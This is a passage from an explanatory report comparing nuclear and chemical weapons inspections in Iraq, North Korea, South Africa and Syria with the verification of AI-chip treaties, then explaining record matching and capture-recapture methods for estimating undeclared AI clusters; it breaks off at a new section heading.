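Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), nearly every country has promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and has to declare its nuclear material to the IAEA. Iraq declared the fuel for its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Inspectors visited regularly and found the fuel where Iraq had said it was.

Meanwhile, Iraq was building calutrons, machines that use magnets to separate uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb, from the more common uranium-238. Some of this work took place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that inspectors had no routine right to enter. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) finds that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite the inspections, because the system focused on declared sites and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

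In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare all its nuclear-weapons work and gave inspectors much wider access. Iraq's first declarations left out its calutrons, which are machines for enriching uranium. In June, inspectors acting on intelligence went to a military site near Fallujah, where guards kept them out while trucks left by another gate. The inspectors followed the trucks and photographed the calutron parts they were carrying. Within two weeks Iraq admitted that it had been enriching uranium. It disclosed more in 1995, after the official who had run its weapons programmes defected.

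Iraq's original declaration had therefore been correct about the reactor fuel but far from complete.

### North Korea: finding the age of plutonium

North Korea's inspection agreement took effect in 1992. In its first declaration, the country reported separating about 90 grams of plutonium, less than the several kilograms needed for a bomb. It said it had done this in one experiment in 1990, using damaged reactor fuel.

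Inspectors could test this account because plutonium changes with age in a predictable way. One of its isotopes, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Separating plutonium from spent fuel removes any americium already there, which then builds up again from zero. After t years, the ratio is:

americium-241 / plutonium-241 = 2^(t/14.3) − 1

The ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 is about 5% one year after plutonium is separated, 10% after two years and 16% after three. If North Korea had separated all its plutonium in one experiment, every sample should have had the same ratio. Instead, the samples pointed to at least three separations between 1989 and 1991. The composition of the nuclear waste didn't match the declared plutonium either.

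American satellite images also showed two undeclared sites that appeared to contain nuclear waste. The IAEA asked to inspect them in February 1993, and North Korea refused. In March it announced that it would leave the NPT, but it suspended the decision a day before it was due to take effect. In 1994 North Korea left the IAEA and also unloaded its reactor without letting inspectors set aside the fuel rods that could have revealed how much plutonium the reactor had made.

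The samples were strong evidence that the declaration was false, but they couldn't show how much plutonium was missing. The amount might have been a few grams or enough for one or two bombs, and inspectors never got the access they needed to find out.

### South Africa: reconstructing fifteen years of production

South Africa had secretly built six nuclear bombs. Before its inspection agreement took effect in September 1991, it dismantled them, melted down the uranium and returned it to the state's Atomic Energy Corporation. The inventory it submitted in October did not mention the bombs.

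Member states asked the IAEA to verify that this inventory was complete. The agency's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes how a team of senior inspectors did this. South Africa first provided the operating records of the pilot plant that produced its highly enriched uranium, but the team considered them insufficient. South Africa then added the accounts of both its enrichment plants, information on imports, and the pilot plant's electricity use since 1980. Agreements of this kind required countries to keep records for only five years, but many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s. The team could not examine them all, so it checked a random selection for consistency and studied the periods when production had fluctuated.

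The team also checked whether the uranium-235 entering each plant matched the amount leaving it in the enriched product and the depleted uranium left over. Neither plant's figures balanced. A possible reason at the pilot plant was that its managers had no formal quality-control programme for measurements of depleted uranium, because they thought the material had little financial value.

In an example with invented numbers, a plant takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium, of which 0.711% is uranium-235, and produces 400 kg of uranium enriched to 80%. The natural uranium contains 711 kg of uranium-235 and the product contains 320 kg, so the other 391 kg should be in the 99.6 tonnes of depleted uranium, at a concentration of 0.393%. If the plant's instruments read 0.373% instead, about 20 kg of uranium-235 would seem to be missing. The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium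 as roughly enough for a bomb.

In September 1992 the team reported that it had found no evidence that the inventory or the list of facilities was incomplete. The pilot plant's operating records were consistent with one another and with its declared production. Acting on information it had received, the team had also visited Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari Desert. It saw a metal building with a large concrete ramp, took environmental samples and found no evidence of nuclear testing.

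On 24 March 1993 South Africa's president disclosed the weapons programme. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reports that South Africa had dug two shafts at Vastrap for underground nuclear tests. The earlier finding about the site was still literally true, because South Africa had abandoned the shafts unused and there was no test for samples to reveal.

The team made four more visits after its 1992 report and examined many thousands of operating records. Explanations from the plant's staff helped it greatly reduce the discrepancy at the pilot plant. It also used the records, including technical reports on chemical losses, to estimate how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced. The IAEA concluded that this amount was consistent with the inventory.

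The 1991 inventory therefore seems to have been complete for highly enriched uranium, even though the inspectors who first checked it did not know that the uranium had been in bombs. However, Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's inspectors, says in the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* that the figures matched in 1993 because the agency had added previously unreported uranium from the weapons. But the agency's audit found that all of this uranium was back with the Atomic Energy Corporation and under inspection when the agreement took effect.

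By September 1993, inspectors had also yet to explain the discrepancy at the second enrichment plant, which made low-enriched uranium and was a lower priority. Nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into the weapons programme, because staff had regarded it as ordinary metal. South Africa had also destroyed most of the programme's classified documents by the day before the president's announcement.

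### Syria: a declaration that keeps growing

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared its stockpile and 27 production facilities. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that all 27 facilities and all the declared chemicals removed from the country in 2014 were destroyed.

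Even so, the OPCW has never accepted the declaration as complete. Its specialists began looking for gaps in 2014, and Syria amended the declaration repeatedly in response. By May 2026 they had reported 26 issues and resolved seven. The other 19 involved large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared or that inspectors had not verified.

Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and its successor gave inspectors much better access. Syria had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW had information about more than 100 others that might have been involved in the chemical weapons programme. By May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 of these, collected 19 samples and interviewed former weapons experts. Samples from buried barrels contained two chemical warfare agents.

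That month a team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. UN News' *Syria* reports that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. In June the government amended the declaration again, adding a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites, according to Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014*.

In August, OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the undeclared aerial bombs, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports. In early November a team identified what was probably more equipment for making or using chemical weapons. By late November the government had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic edition.

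The OPCW (2026) has started a full inventory of the sites, equipment and munitions of Syria's chemical weapons programme. In July its Executive Council restored the rights that Syria had lost in 2021, but it also urged Syria to keep looking for any remaining weapons, so the vote was not a finding that Syria's declaration was complete.

Access has not always been enough. Syria's army is investigating how 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a location near Aleppo that the OPCW already knew about. Inspectors left the country in March 2026 because of threats, and the government says Israeli attacks have forced it to cancel inspection visits.

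The UN ambassador of Russia, an ally of Assad, said in September that he had "reasonable doubts" about what the OPCW attributed to the former government, according to The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026). Russia's objections are mainly about who was responsible. The new government has reasons to blame its predecessor, but the bombs and rockets are strong evidence that the declaration was incomplete.

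### What the IAEA changed

*The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, training material from the American government laboratory PNNL, traces the Additional Protocol, the IAEA's main reform, to the agency's experience in Iraq, South Africa and North Korea. A country signs the protocol in addition to its existing safeguards agreement. The IAEA's board approved a model text in 1997, and 144 countries had a protocol in force at the end of 2025. The agency also began to use more sources of information.

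| | Before the reforms | After the reforms |
|---|---|---|
| What the country declares | Nuclear material and the facilities that use it | Also uranium mines, related research, and the manufacture and export of special equipment |
| Where inspectors can go | Routinely, only to agreed points in declared facilities | Anywhere on a nuclear site, and to some places outside it |
| Notice | Usually a day to a week | Usually a day, or two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting |
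| Environmental samples | Not routine | Routine on nuclear sites, and possible at other places that the IAEA names |
| Information | Mainly the country's own reports and the inspectors' findings | Also trade data, publications, satellite images and tips from other governments |

Environmental samples would have been especially useful in Iraq. Enrichment releases tiny particles of uranium that settle on nearby surfaces and can stay there for years. An inspector can wipe a wall with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory can determine from the particles whether anyone has enriched uranium there.

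Even with this wider access, a country can restrict what inspectors see to protect secrets. If it can't let them into a location outside its nuclear sites, it must make a reasonable effort to answer their questions another way, such as by letting them take samples at an adjacent location. The IAEA also has no spies of its own. Baker notes that it depends on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies to identify suspicious sites.

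For a country with both agreements in force, the IAEA evaluates all its information together and may reach what it calls the broader conclusion, which it reviews every year. The Belfer Center quotes the IAEA's wording, which reports no indication of diversion of declared material and "no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities", and so concludes that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". Without an Additional Protocol, the IAEA's conclusion covers only the declared material.

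The first two statements describe what inspectors found, and the third is a conclusion drawn from them. None gives a maximum amount of material that could still be hidden or a probability that nothing is, so they lack the tolerance and level of confidence that a testable claim about chips would need. The conclusion also covers only one year at a time and is not a claim that inspectors searched the whole country.

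In 1992 the IAEA used similar words about South Africa without knowing about the country's bomb programme. The IAEA did not draw the broader conclusion for South Africa until its statement for 2010, 19 years after the country's first declaration and eight years after it adopted the Additional Protocol.

Baker reports that the IAEA's system has had no known major failures in countries with an Additional Protocol. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because a country that successfully deceived inspectors would not be among the known failures.

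### What the four cases support

In both Iraq and South Africa, the inspectors' first checks largely agreed with what the government had declared. But Iraq was hiding an enrichment programme, while South Africa had apparently declared all its highly enriched uranium. Consistency within a government's own account therefore did little to help inspectors tell a false declaration from a true one.

Physical evidence was much more informative. The calutron parts, the age of the plutonium and the agents in the buried barrels each contradicted a declaration, and officials could not alter them by editing records. But inspectors had to be in the right place to find this evidence. They got there through intelligence in Iraq and only after a change of government in Syria.

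Cooperation seems to have saved a lot of time. The IAEA resolved its main questions about South Africa's highly enriched uranium in about two years. In Syria, by contrast, more than a decade of work had resolved only seven issues, and inspectors found the hidden munitions within 18 months of the change of government.

The comparison probably overstates how much cooperation would help with a government that is still hiding something. South Africa had already given up its bombs, and Syria's new leaders were exposing the previous government's programme. Good access also did not mean full disclosure. For more than a year, South Africa opened every site that inspectors asked to see while keeping its weapons programme secret.

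Past production was the hardest part to verify. Inspectors could weigh South Africa's existing uranium, but they had to reconstruct past production from records that managers had kept for financial reasons. In North Korea, the best remaining evidence of past production was in the reactor's fuel, but the operators disturbed the fuel before inspectors could use that evidence.

### How far the comparison holds for AI chips

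Baker argues that verifying an AI treaty could have a lot in common with nuclear arms control. Both involve companies as well as governments, sensitive information, opponents with large resources, and national inventories of items with civilian and military uses. The table compares the properties that matter most for finding undeclared stocks.

| | Nuclear material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| How inspectors count it | Mostly by weighing and sampling | One by one, using identifiers |
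| Who makes it | Any country that can build an enrichment or reprocessing plant | A few advanced factories |
| Traces | Radiation, and particles that can remain for years | Heat and power use while running, and none once someone removes the chips |
| Movement | A few kilograms matter, but radiation detectors may notice them | Thousands of chips matter, but they can travel as ordinary freight |
| Civilian use | Mostly at specialised, licensed sites | Millions of chips, in ordinary data centres |
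| Ageing | Still usable in a bomb after decades | Less valuable as faster chips appear |

The clearest advantage of chips over nuclear material is that they can be counted individually. A small error in measuring depleted uranium can make it look as though a bomb is missing, but inspectors can check whether each chip is in its rack. The closest nuclear precedent is a small part of the work in South Africa, where inspectors compared the identification numbers on leftover weapon components with the programme's log books and found that they matched.

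Chips also come from fewer places. Iraq could build calutrons in its own workshops, whereas very few countries could make an advanced AI chip without foreign suppliers. A verifier may therefore find a production record outside the country under inspection, but the supplier may not want to share it. South Africa withheld the shipping documents for some of its imported uranium to keep its suppliers' names confidential.

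The lack of traces is the most serious disadvantage. If someone removed 5,000 H100s from a hall last week, swipe samples from the walls would not prove that the chips had been there, and the hall's electricity records would not show what had used the power. No equivalent of the americium test could show when the owner acquired the chips or how many there had been.

An undeclared stock of AI chips is harder to interpret than one of highly enriched uranium because the chips are in wide civilian use. A crate of H100s in an unmarked warehouse could belong to a reseller who forgot to file a form, whereas uranium found there would be alarming in itself.

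Old production should matter less for chips than for plutonium. A country that hid plutonium in 1990 could still use it in a bomb today, whereas newer chips soon outnumber and outperform old ones. But a stock of 100,000 recent chips could be dangerous for several years.

Baker concludes that, with the right preparation, the main foreseeable difficulties of verifying an AI treaty through its chips would be no worse than those nuclear arms control has managed. On secrecy, he notes that nearly all countries disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear-weapon bases. His rough calculations suggest that inspecting data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections or less. But he warns that countries may be less willing to pay for it, because AI security tended to be a low priority when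 he was writing.

These arguments are stronger on whether governments could accept inspections than on whether inspectors would find a hidden cluster. The IAEA looks for undeclared sites using intelligence, trade data, satellite images and environmental samples. All of these except the samples have an equivalent for chips, so verifiers would have to rely more on supply-chain records.

Baker recommends starting with a limited verification system that has the legal powers to expand quickly, since all the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones. South Africa's experience suggests starting with records. Inspectors could reconstruct its production only because the plants had kept files much longer than the rules required. Governments could require chipmakers, packaging firms and server manufacturers to keep their production and sales records now, years before any treaty gives inspectors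 the right to read them.

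## Matching the sources and estimating what all of them missed

Before a verifier can use sales ledgers, satellite images and inspection reports to find missing chips, it has to work out which of their records describe chips already in the registry. It can then count the clusters that appear in an outside source but not in the registry, and use the overlap between the lists to estimate how many clusters are on none of them.

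### Putting the records in the same terms

The verifier first has to convert every record to a common unit, such as AI chips. Ambiguous product names can cause mistakes. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 chips, and a GB200 NVL72 rack contains 36 superchips, or 72 B200s. Epoch AI finds that when people in the industry refer to 50,000 "GB200 NVL72 chips", they usually mean 50,000 B200s. A verifier who read this as 50,000 superchips would count 100,000 B200s, which is 50,000 too many.

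All the records also have to describe the same day. If the sales records don't give delivery dates, the verifier has to assume a delay. Epoch AI, for example, allows one quarter between a chip's sale and its installation. Planned clusters cause a similar problem. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compared its list of large AI clusters with estimates of chip production, and counted only clusters that were confirmed to be running. The planned clusters on its list would have added 920,000 H100s, some of which may already have been in the production estimates.

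Each conversion to a chip count needs a range. Suppose the registry lists 8,000 H100s at one site, while the seller's ledger shows that the owner bought 1,250 eight-chip servers for it, or 10,000 H100s. Satellite images suggest the site has 12 megawatts of IT power. With the overhead of 1.74 used earlier for servers and networks, that could run about 9,900 H100s or 6,900 B200s. If the power estimate could also be wrong by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the range widens to between 4,900 and 13,800 chips.

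The images are therefore consistent with both the registry and the ledger, so only the ledger is evidence that 2,000 chips are missing. A verifier who kept only the figure of 9,900 would have wrongly thought that the images confirmed the ledger.

### Matching the records

Serial numbers are the best basis for a match. Where a source doesn't have them, the verifier has to compare the owner, place, chip model and date. Each record then goes into one of three groups.

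| Group | What the verifier may have found |
|---|---|
| Matched | A declared cluster, or two different clusters that look alike on paper |
| Registry only | A cluster that the outside source missed, a false or outdated entry, or a missed match |
| Outside source only | An undeclared cluster, a site that the rule doesn't cover, or a missed match |

If two records of the same chip aren't matched, the chip wrongly appears to be missing from one of the sources. Suppose a manufacturer's ledger lists 10,000 chips in a country, and owners have registered 9,700 of them but mistyped 1% of the serial numbers. An exact comparison would leave 397 chips in the ledger with no registry entry. Of these, 300 are unregistered and 97 are registered under mistyped serial numbers.

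The verifier could correct most of the errors by accepting serial numbers that differ by one digit. But chips from one batch may have neighbouring numbers, so this looser rule could match an unregistered chip to a registered neighbour and hide a real omission. It is safer to make all the exact matches first and apply the looser rule only to the records that remain. Only 97 registry entries would then be left, so the looser rule could hide at most 97 of the 300 missing chips.

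Without serial numbers, both kinds of error become more likely. A grid application from Wildcat LLC would not match a registry entry under Meta, the company behind it. A false match could also occur if a cloud company installed two clusters of 1,000 H100s in the same city in the same month and declared only one. Owner, place, model and date would all agree, so the verifier could match a photograph of the undeclared cluster to the declared one. An owner and a tenant may also both report the same cluster, so the verifier has to merge their records before counting.

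*Invisible to the Machine* (2026), a study of how AI systems recommend restaurants in Bali, shows how large matching errors can be. The researchers compared their census of 4,776 venues, built from Google listings, with Foursquare's listings. Strict name matching made the comparison useless. They removed duplicates and stale entries, then checked a random sample of 120 unmatched Foursquare entries by hand and found that a third were in the census.

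A company that sells marketing tools to restaurants paid for the study, but the matching problem is unrelated to its product. Cafes display their names and keep the same address for years, so they ought to be easier to match than clusters owned through shell companies. A verifier should therefore use the same hand check, and also apply it to a random sample of the matched records, because a wrong match there would hide an omission.

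### Comparing lists that nobody wants to share

Chipmakers and cloud companies may refuse to hand over their serial numbers. Zander, Andrew and Armitage (2017), in *Collaborative and Privacy-Preserving Estimation of IP Address Space Utilisation*, solved a similar problem for internet addresses. Applied to two companies with lists of chips, their method would work like this:

1. Each company encrypts its serial numbers with its own secret key, shuffles them and sends them to the other.
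2. Each company encrypts the list it has received with its own key, shuffles it again and sends it back.
3. The encryption gives the same result whichever key comes first, so a chip on both lists now has the same code on both. The companies count the codes that the lists share.

Neither company learns the other's serial numbers. Zander and colleagues made the method practical for lists of more than a billion addresses by having every party select the same sample of addresses before encrypting them.

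The result is only a count, which is enough for the estimates described below but doesn't identify the missing chips, so somebody would still need the right to ask for them. A single mistyped digit also produces a completely different code, so approximate matching is impossible afterwards. The method assumes that all the parties follow the procedure honestly, even if they are curious about each other's data. It would not catch a company that left 5,000 chips off its list before encrypting it.

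### Estimating the total from two lists

Matching two lists shows which clusters are on only one of them, and capture-recapture estimates how many are on neither. Biologists developed the method to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them, release them and catch a second batch. If 40% of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about 40% of all the fish.

For clusters, the registry can serve as the first catch and satellite imagery as the second. Let n1 be the number of clusters in the registry, n2 the number found in images, m the number on both lists and N the unknown total. If the images reveal the same share of registered clusters as of all clusters, then

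m / n1 = n2 / N, and so N = n1 × n2 / m

Suppose the registry lists 400 clusters, imagery finds 150, and 120 are on both lists. Imagery has then found 30% of the registered clusters. If it has also found 30% of all clusters, the total is 150 / 0.30 = 500.

The two lists together contain 400 + 150 − 120 = 430 different clusters, which leaves 70 on neither. Multiplying the number of clusters found only in the registry by the number found only in images, then dividing by the number on both lists, gives the same answer: 280 × 30 / 120 = 70. The registry is missing 100 clusters in total, made up of the 70 on neither list and the 30 found only in images.

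With small numbers, the formula tends to give totals that are slightly too high. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, set out a standard correction, the Chapman estimator:

N = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

It gives 499 clusters in this example. The accompanying variance formula gives a standard error of about 17, so a rough 95% interval runs from 466 to 533.

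### Why the pooled figure can mislead

The interval looks reassuringly narrow, but it may be in the wrong place. The next table splits the same clusters by size.

| | Registry | Images | On both | Estimated total | Seen at least once | On neither list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large clusters | 200 | 130 | 110 | 236 | 220 | 16 |
| Small clusters | 200 | 20 | 10 | 400 | 210 | 190 |
| Sum of the two rows | 400 | 150 | 120 | 636 | 430 | 206 |
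| Pooled calculation | 400 | 150 | 120 | 500 | 430 | 70 |

The estimated number of clusters on neither list has almost tripled, from 70 to 206, with no new data. The images revealed 55% of the registered large clusters but only 5% of the registered small ones. The registry listed 85% of the large clusters found in images and 50% of the small ones. Large clusters therefore tend to be on both lists and small ones on neither. This makes the overlap large, so the pooled calculation overestimates what share of all clusters the lists cover.

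The pooled interval of 466 to 533 doesn't include 636 because it allows only for chance, not for this kind of error. If only one list had favoured large clusters, the pooled estimate would have been about right. Pooling fails when both lists favour the same clusters, which is likely here because large clusters are harder to hide from both regulators and satellites.

Splitting the data makes the estimate less precise. The estimate of 400 small clusters depends on only ten that appear on both lists. With seven matches it would be 571, and with 14 it would be 286. The Chapman estimator lowers it from 400 to 383, with a rough 95% interval from 240 to 530. Clusters within each group may also differ in how easy they are to find, since a cluster of 20 chips is harder to find than one of 500, but splitting the small clusters again would leave too few matches to use.

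The number of unseen clusters can also be a poor guide to how much computing capacity they hold. If the large clusters average 5,000 H100e and the small ones 200, the 16 unseen large clusters hold 80,000 H100e, more than twice the 38,000 held by the 190 unseen small ones. Anyone testing a claim with a tolerance in H100e would have to convert cluster counts to capacity in this way.

### What the method assumes

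Zander and colleagues list four standard assumptions: each item can be identified consistently on every list, the population is closed (all the lists cover the same one), every item has the same chance of being listed, and appearing on one list doesn't affect the chance of appearing on another. They add that every listed item must be real. The table shows how much a modest violation of each assumption would change the result in the example.

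| Assumption | Example of a violation | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Closed population | Ten clusters open after the registry date, and images reveal them all | Rises from 500 to 533 |
| Correct matching | The verifier misses 20 of the 120 true matches | Rises from 500 to 600 |
| Correct matching | The verifier wrongly matches ten unlisted clusters to registry entries | Falls from 500 to 462 |
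| Only real entries | Analysts mistake 15 factories for AI clusters | Rises from 500 to 550 |
| Equal chances | Both lists favour large clusters | Falls from 636 to 500 |
| Independent lists | Analysts use registry addresses to find 40 more clusters in images | Falls from 500 to 475 |

Each missed match adds about five clusters to the estimate, because the number of matches is in the denominator of the formula. The matching therefore has to be very good for the estimate to be useful.

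Independence is the hardest assumption to defend for AI chips. An owner who keeps a cluster out of the registry will probably also choose a building without obvious cooling fans and buy the chips through a shell company. Clusters missing from one list would then be more likely to be missing from the others, and the estimate would be too low. Zander and colleagues warn that such differences between items look the same in the data as a real link between the lists.

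Public sources on AI chips already depend on one another. Epoch AI found Amazon and Microsoft sites in New Albany, Ohio, while looking for one of Meta's, so its list of data centres is more likely to miss isolated sites. It also uses ownership figures to infer the chips at some data centres, and estimates xAI's total chips from the company's data centres. Agreement between the ownership and data-centre data sets would therefore be weak evidence that either was complete.

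A registry's keeper could also unintentionally destroy the evidence of missing clusters by updating the registry before anyone compares the lists. If the keeper added the 30 clusters found only in images, the registry would have 430 clusters and all 150 in the images would match. The estimate would become 430 × 150 / 150 = 430, and the registry would appear complete. *Invisible to the Machine* has a mild form of this problem. It added some venues to its census because AI systems had mentioned them, then cited the high share of AI mentions that matched the census as evidence that the census was nearly complete. A verifier should keep a dated copy of each list from before the comparison.

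### Using random inspections as the second list

A verifier can guarantee independence by making one of the lists a random sample. *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (2023) calls this design the only sure way to achieve independence in practice. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) advises drawing the sample after the other list has closed, so that the sample can't affect who joins that list. For chips, this means choosing the inspection sites only after owners have filed their registry returns. Otherwise an owner who expected an inspection could quickly register the cluster.

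Suppose a country has 10,000 buildings with enough power for a cluster above the reporting threshold, and the registry places clusters in 400 of them. Inspectors visit 1,000 of the 10,000 buildings at random. They find registered clusters in 40, undeclared clusters in 12 and none in the other 948. Of the 960 visited buildings without a registry entry, 12 had a cluster, or 1.25%. Applying that rate to all 9,600 buildings without an entry gives an estimate of 120 undeclared clusters and a total of 520.

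Doerfler and colleagues derive this estimator and its variance for counting cases of disease, where one list comes from voluntary testing and the other from a random sample. They applied the method to a cancer registry in Georgia, with a random sample of 200 patients. For undeclared clusters, their formula gives a 95% interval of about 56 to 184.

This design gives a sound estimate however the registry is biased, even if owners hid only their largest clusters or only those in one province. But the list of 10,000 buildings must include every place where a cluster could be, and inspectors must recognise any cluster they visit. If they overlooked 30% of the hidden clusters, the 12 they found would imply about 170 undeclared clusters instead of 120. The inspections would also take a lot of staff time. The six American export control officers in Asia, each making one visit a week, would need more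 than three years for 1,000 visits.

### Adding a third list

If the verifier can't take a random sample, a third list can reveal some of the dependence between the other two. Suppose the verifier has already found 430 clusters and adds sales records that list 175.

| In the registry | In images | In sales records | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 60 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 60 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 70 |
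| Yes | No | No | 210 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 10 |
| No | Yes | No | 20 |
| No | No | Yes | 35 |
| No | No | No | Unknown |

The verifier can use the sales records to find clusters that are on neither of the original lists. Of the 175 clusters in the sales records, 60 are also in both the registry and the images, 70 are in the registry but not the images, and 10 are in the images but not the registry. If the registry and the images were independent, about 70 × 10 / 60 = 12 should be in neither. The actual number is 35, about three times as many.

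The verifier can now correct the estimate for clusters outside the sales records. Under independence, 210 × 20 / 60 = 70 of these clusters would be on none of the lists. If the same factor of three applies, the number is 3 × 70 = 210. Adding the 465 clusters already seen gives a total of 675, compared with 500 from the registry and images alone.

This is a simple case of a log-linear model, the kind that Zander and colleagues use. Such a model expresses the logarithm of each count in the table as a sum of terms, with one for each list and one for each pair of lists that overlap more or less than chance would predict. Three lists give seven known counts, so the model can have at most seven terms. It leaves out the eighth, which would allow the link between the registry and the images to be stronger or weaker for clusters missing from the sales records. For those clusters, the factor of three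 is therefore an assumption that the data can't test.

With more lists, a verifier can relax this assumption, but the number of possible terms in the model doubles with each added list. Zander and colleagues warn that including all of them usually leads to overfitting, where the model fits chance patterns in the data. They choose a model by weighing its fit against its complexity. Two analysts could reasonably choose different models and report different totals, so a treaty body should agree on a selection rule before it sees the data.

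A latent class model is another way to handle unequal chances. It assumes that the population contains a few hidden types, which could correspond to large commercial clusters and small private ones, and estimates each type's chance of being on each list. Zander and colleagues found that the model begins to overestimate the total when there are too many types.

*Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) describes a method based on sample coverage. For three lists, the method estimates coverage from the average share of each list's entries that also appear on another list, which is about 71% in the paper's example. The method can be used when lists are dependent and items have unequal chances of being listed, but it sometimes produces impossible results.

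### Clusters with no chance of being listed

All these methods learn about unseen clusters from similar ones that somebody has seen. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) explains that the task reduces to estimating the chance that an item appears on at least one list. Dividing the number seen by that chance gives the estimated total. In the pooled example, 430 clusters were seen and the estimated chance is 86%, so the estimated total is 500 clusters.

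The division cannot estimate the size of a group that has no chance of appearing on any list. Suppose a government also has 50 clusters in old military tunnels, with chips from a state factory and power from its own generators. None of them could appear in the registry, the images or the sales records, so every count in the three-list table would stay the same, and so would the estimate of 675. A fourth or fifth list would help only if those clusters had some chance of appearing on it, as they might if it came from an informant inside the military.

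Zander and colleagues faced the same limit with internet addresses. A printer behind a firewall may never answer a test signal or contact an outside server, so no source would record its address. They excluded such devices and estimated only the addresses that were observable in principle. A verifier could do the same, but it would have to say that its result covered only detectable clusters, which is much less than a treaty partner wants to know.

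A very small chance of being listed is almost as bad. If each of 100 hidden clusters has a 1% chance of being on at least one list, there is a 37% chance that none of them is on any list. Small clusters may well have chances this low. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, 100 H100e can fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units, the kind found on 43% of American commercial buildings. A search of satellite images might find no small clusters, which would leave no matches between the lists, and the two-list formula could not produce an estimate.

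### How well the method has worked

The best evidence comes from cases where somebody later established the true number. Zander and colleagues tested their estimates on small networks whose operators knew how many addresses were in use. The estimates had much smaller errors than merging the lists and assuming that nothing else existed. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) reports a test of related estimators on Wikidata, a public database that volunteers edit. They settled on the true number of missing entries in five of eight categories. That makes them useful for a first estimate, but three failures in eight would be hard to accept in a treaty dispute.

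For the whole internet, Zander and colleagues had no true figure to check their estimates against. By mid-2014 their sources had recorded 750 million addresses in use, compared with a total of 1.1 to 1.2 billion estimated using their model. The sources had also recorded 5.9 million of an estimated 6.2 million blocks of 256 addresses. By these estimates, the sources covered nearly all the blocks but only about two-thirds of the addresses. A verifier might similarly get a firm estimate of the number of sites while remaining unsure how many chips they contain.

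Census offices have the longest experience with a random second list. After a census, they interview a random sample of households again and match the answers to the census forms. The method is sensitive to errors in the records. The US Census Bureau's survey after the 2000 census first indicated that the census had missed a net 3.3 million people. By 2003 the bureau had found many more duplicate records, and it concluded that the census had counted about 1.3 million people too many. The revision amounted to 1.6% of the population, which would be equivalent to 16,000 chips in an inventory of a million.

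Researchers also use capture-recapture for populations that have reasons to hide or that nobody could fully record, including victims of modern slavery, users of illegal drugs and people killed in wars. The true number usually stays unknown, so the main test is whether different analysts agree. Analysts disagreed about Peru, where the truth commission estimated in 2003 that about 69,000 people had died in the internal conflict. A 2019 reanalysis by Rendon, cited in *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024), put the number at about 48,000. Both analyses relied largely on the same lists of victims, and much of the gap came from how they handled poorly recorded deaths.

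The Bali study shows that an estimate can also go wrong when the lists include different kinds of places. After correcting the matches, the study found 1,789 of Foursquare's 3,516 recent entries in its census, which led to an estimate of about 9,400 places to eat. By back-calculation, strict matching would have found only about 940 matches and put the total near 18,000. Even the corrected figure was hard to interpret, because many of the unmatched Foursquare entries were street stalls or bars inside hotels, and one was a cooking school. The estimate suggests that the census covered only 51% of places of the kinds found on either list, but it doesn't show that the census missed half of Bali's restaurants. A list of AI clusters that also included cryptocurrency mines or racks of gaming cards would distort an estimate in the same way.

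### Prospects for AI chips

No known published study has applied capture-recapture to AI chips or data centres. Existing work measures coverage by comparing a list with a total, as Epoch AI does for its list of data centres. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* compared its list with several totals, including company chip stocks and an outside estimate of China's total computing capacity.

One of its checks comes closer to using a second list. The researchers took the largest publicly known AI models and worked out what fraction had probably been trained on a cluster in their data set. That fraction would estimate the data set's coverage if the models were a random sample of the work done on all clusters. But the largest models run on the largest and best-known clusters, so the check probably overstates coverage, for the same reason as the pooled estimate above. It would also miss a cluster used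 only for secret models. Google and other companies that use their own chips internally have little reason to publicise more than a few of their clusters, so coverage could be worse for TPUs than for H100s.

For AI chips, a verifier can also compare the capture-recapture estimate with a material balance. The split estimate above implied 118,000 H100e on neither list. If production and sales records for the same country left at most 40,000 H100e unaccounted for, either those records or the estimate would be wrong, and the verifier would know to recheck the matching before accusing anyone.

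## What agreement and disagreement among the sources show

Even if a capture-recapture estimate and a material balance agree, both may be wrong. How much a verifier learns from agreement depends on how likely each source was to reveal hidden chips, and on whether the sources tend to miss the same ones.

### How a finding changes the odds

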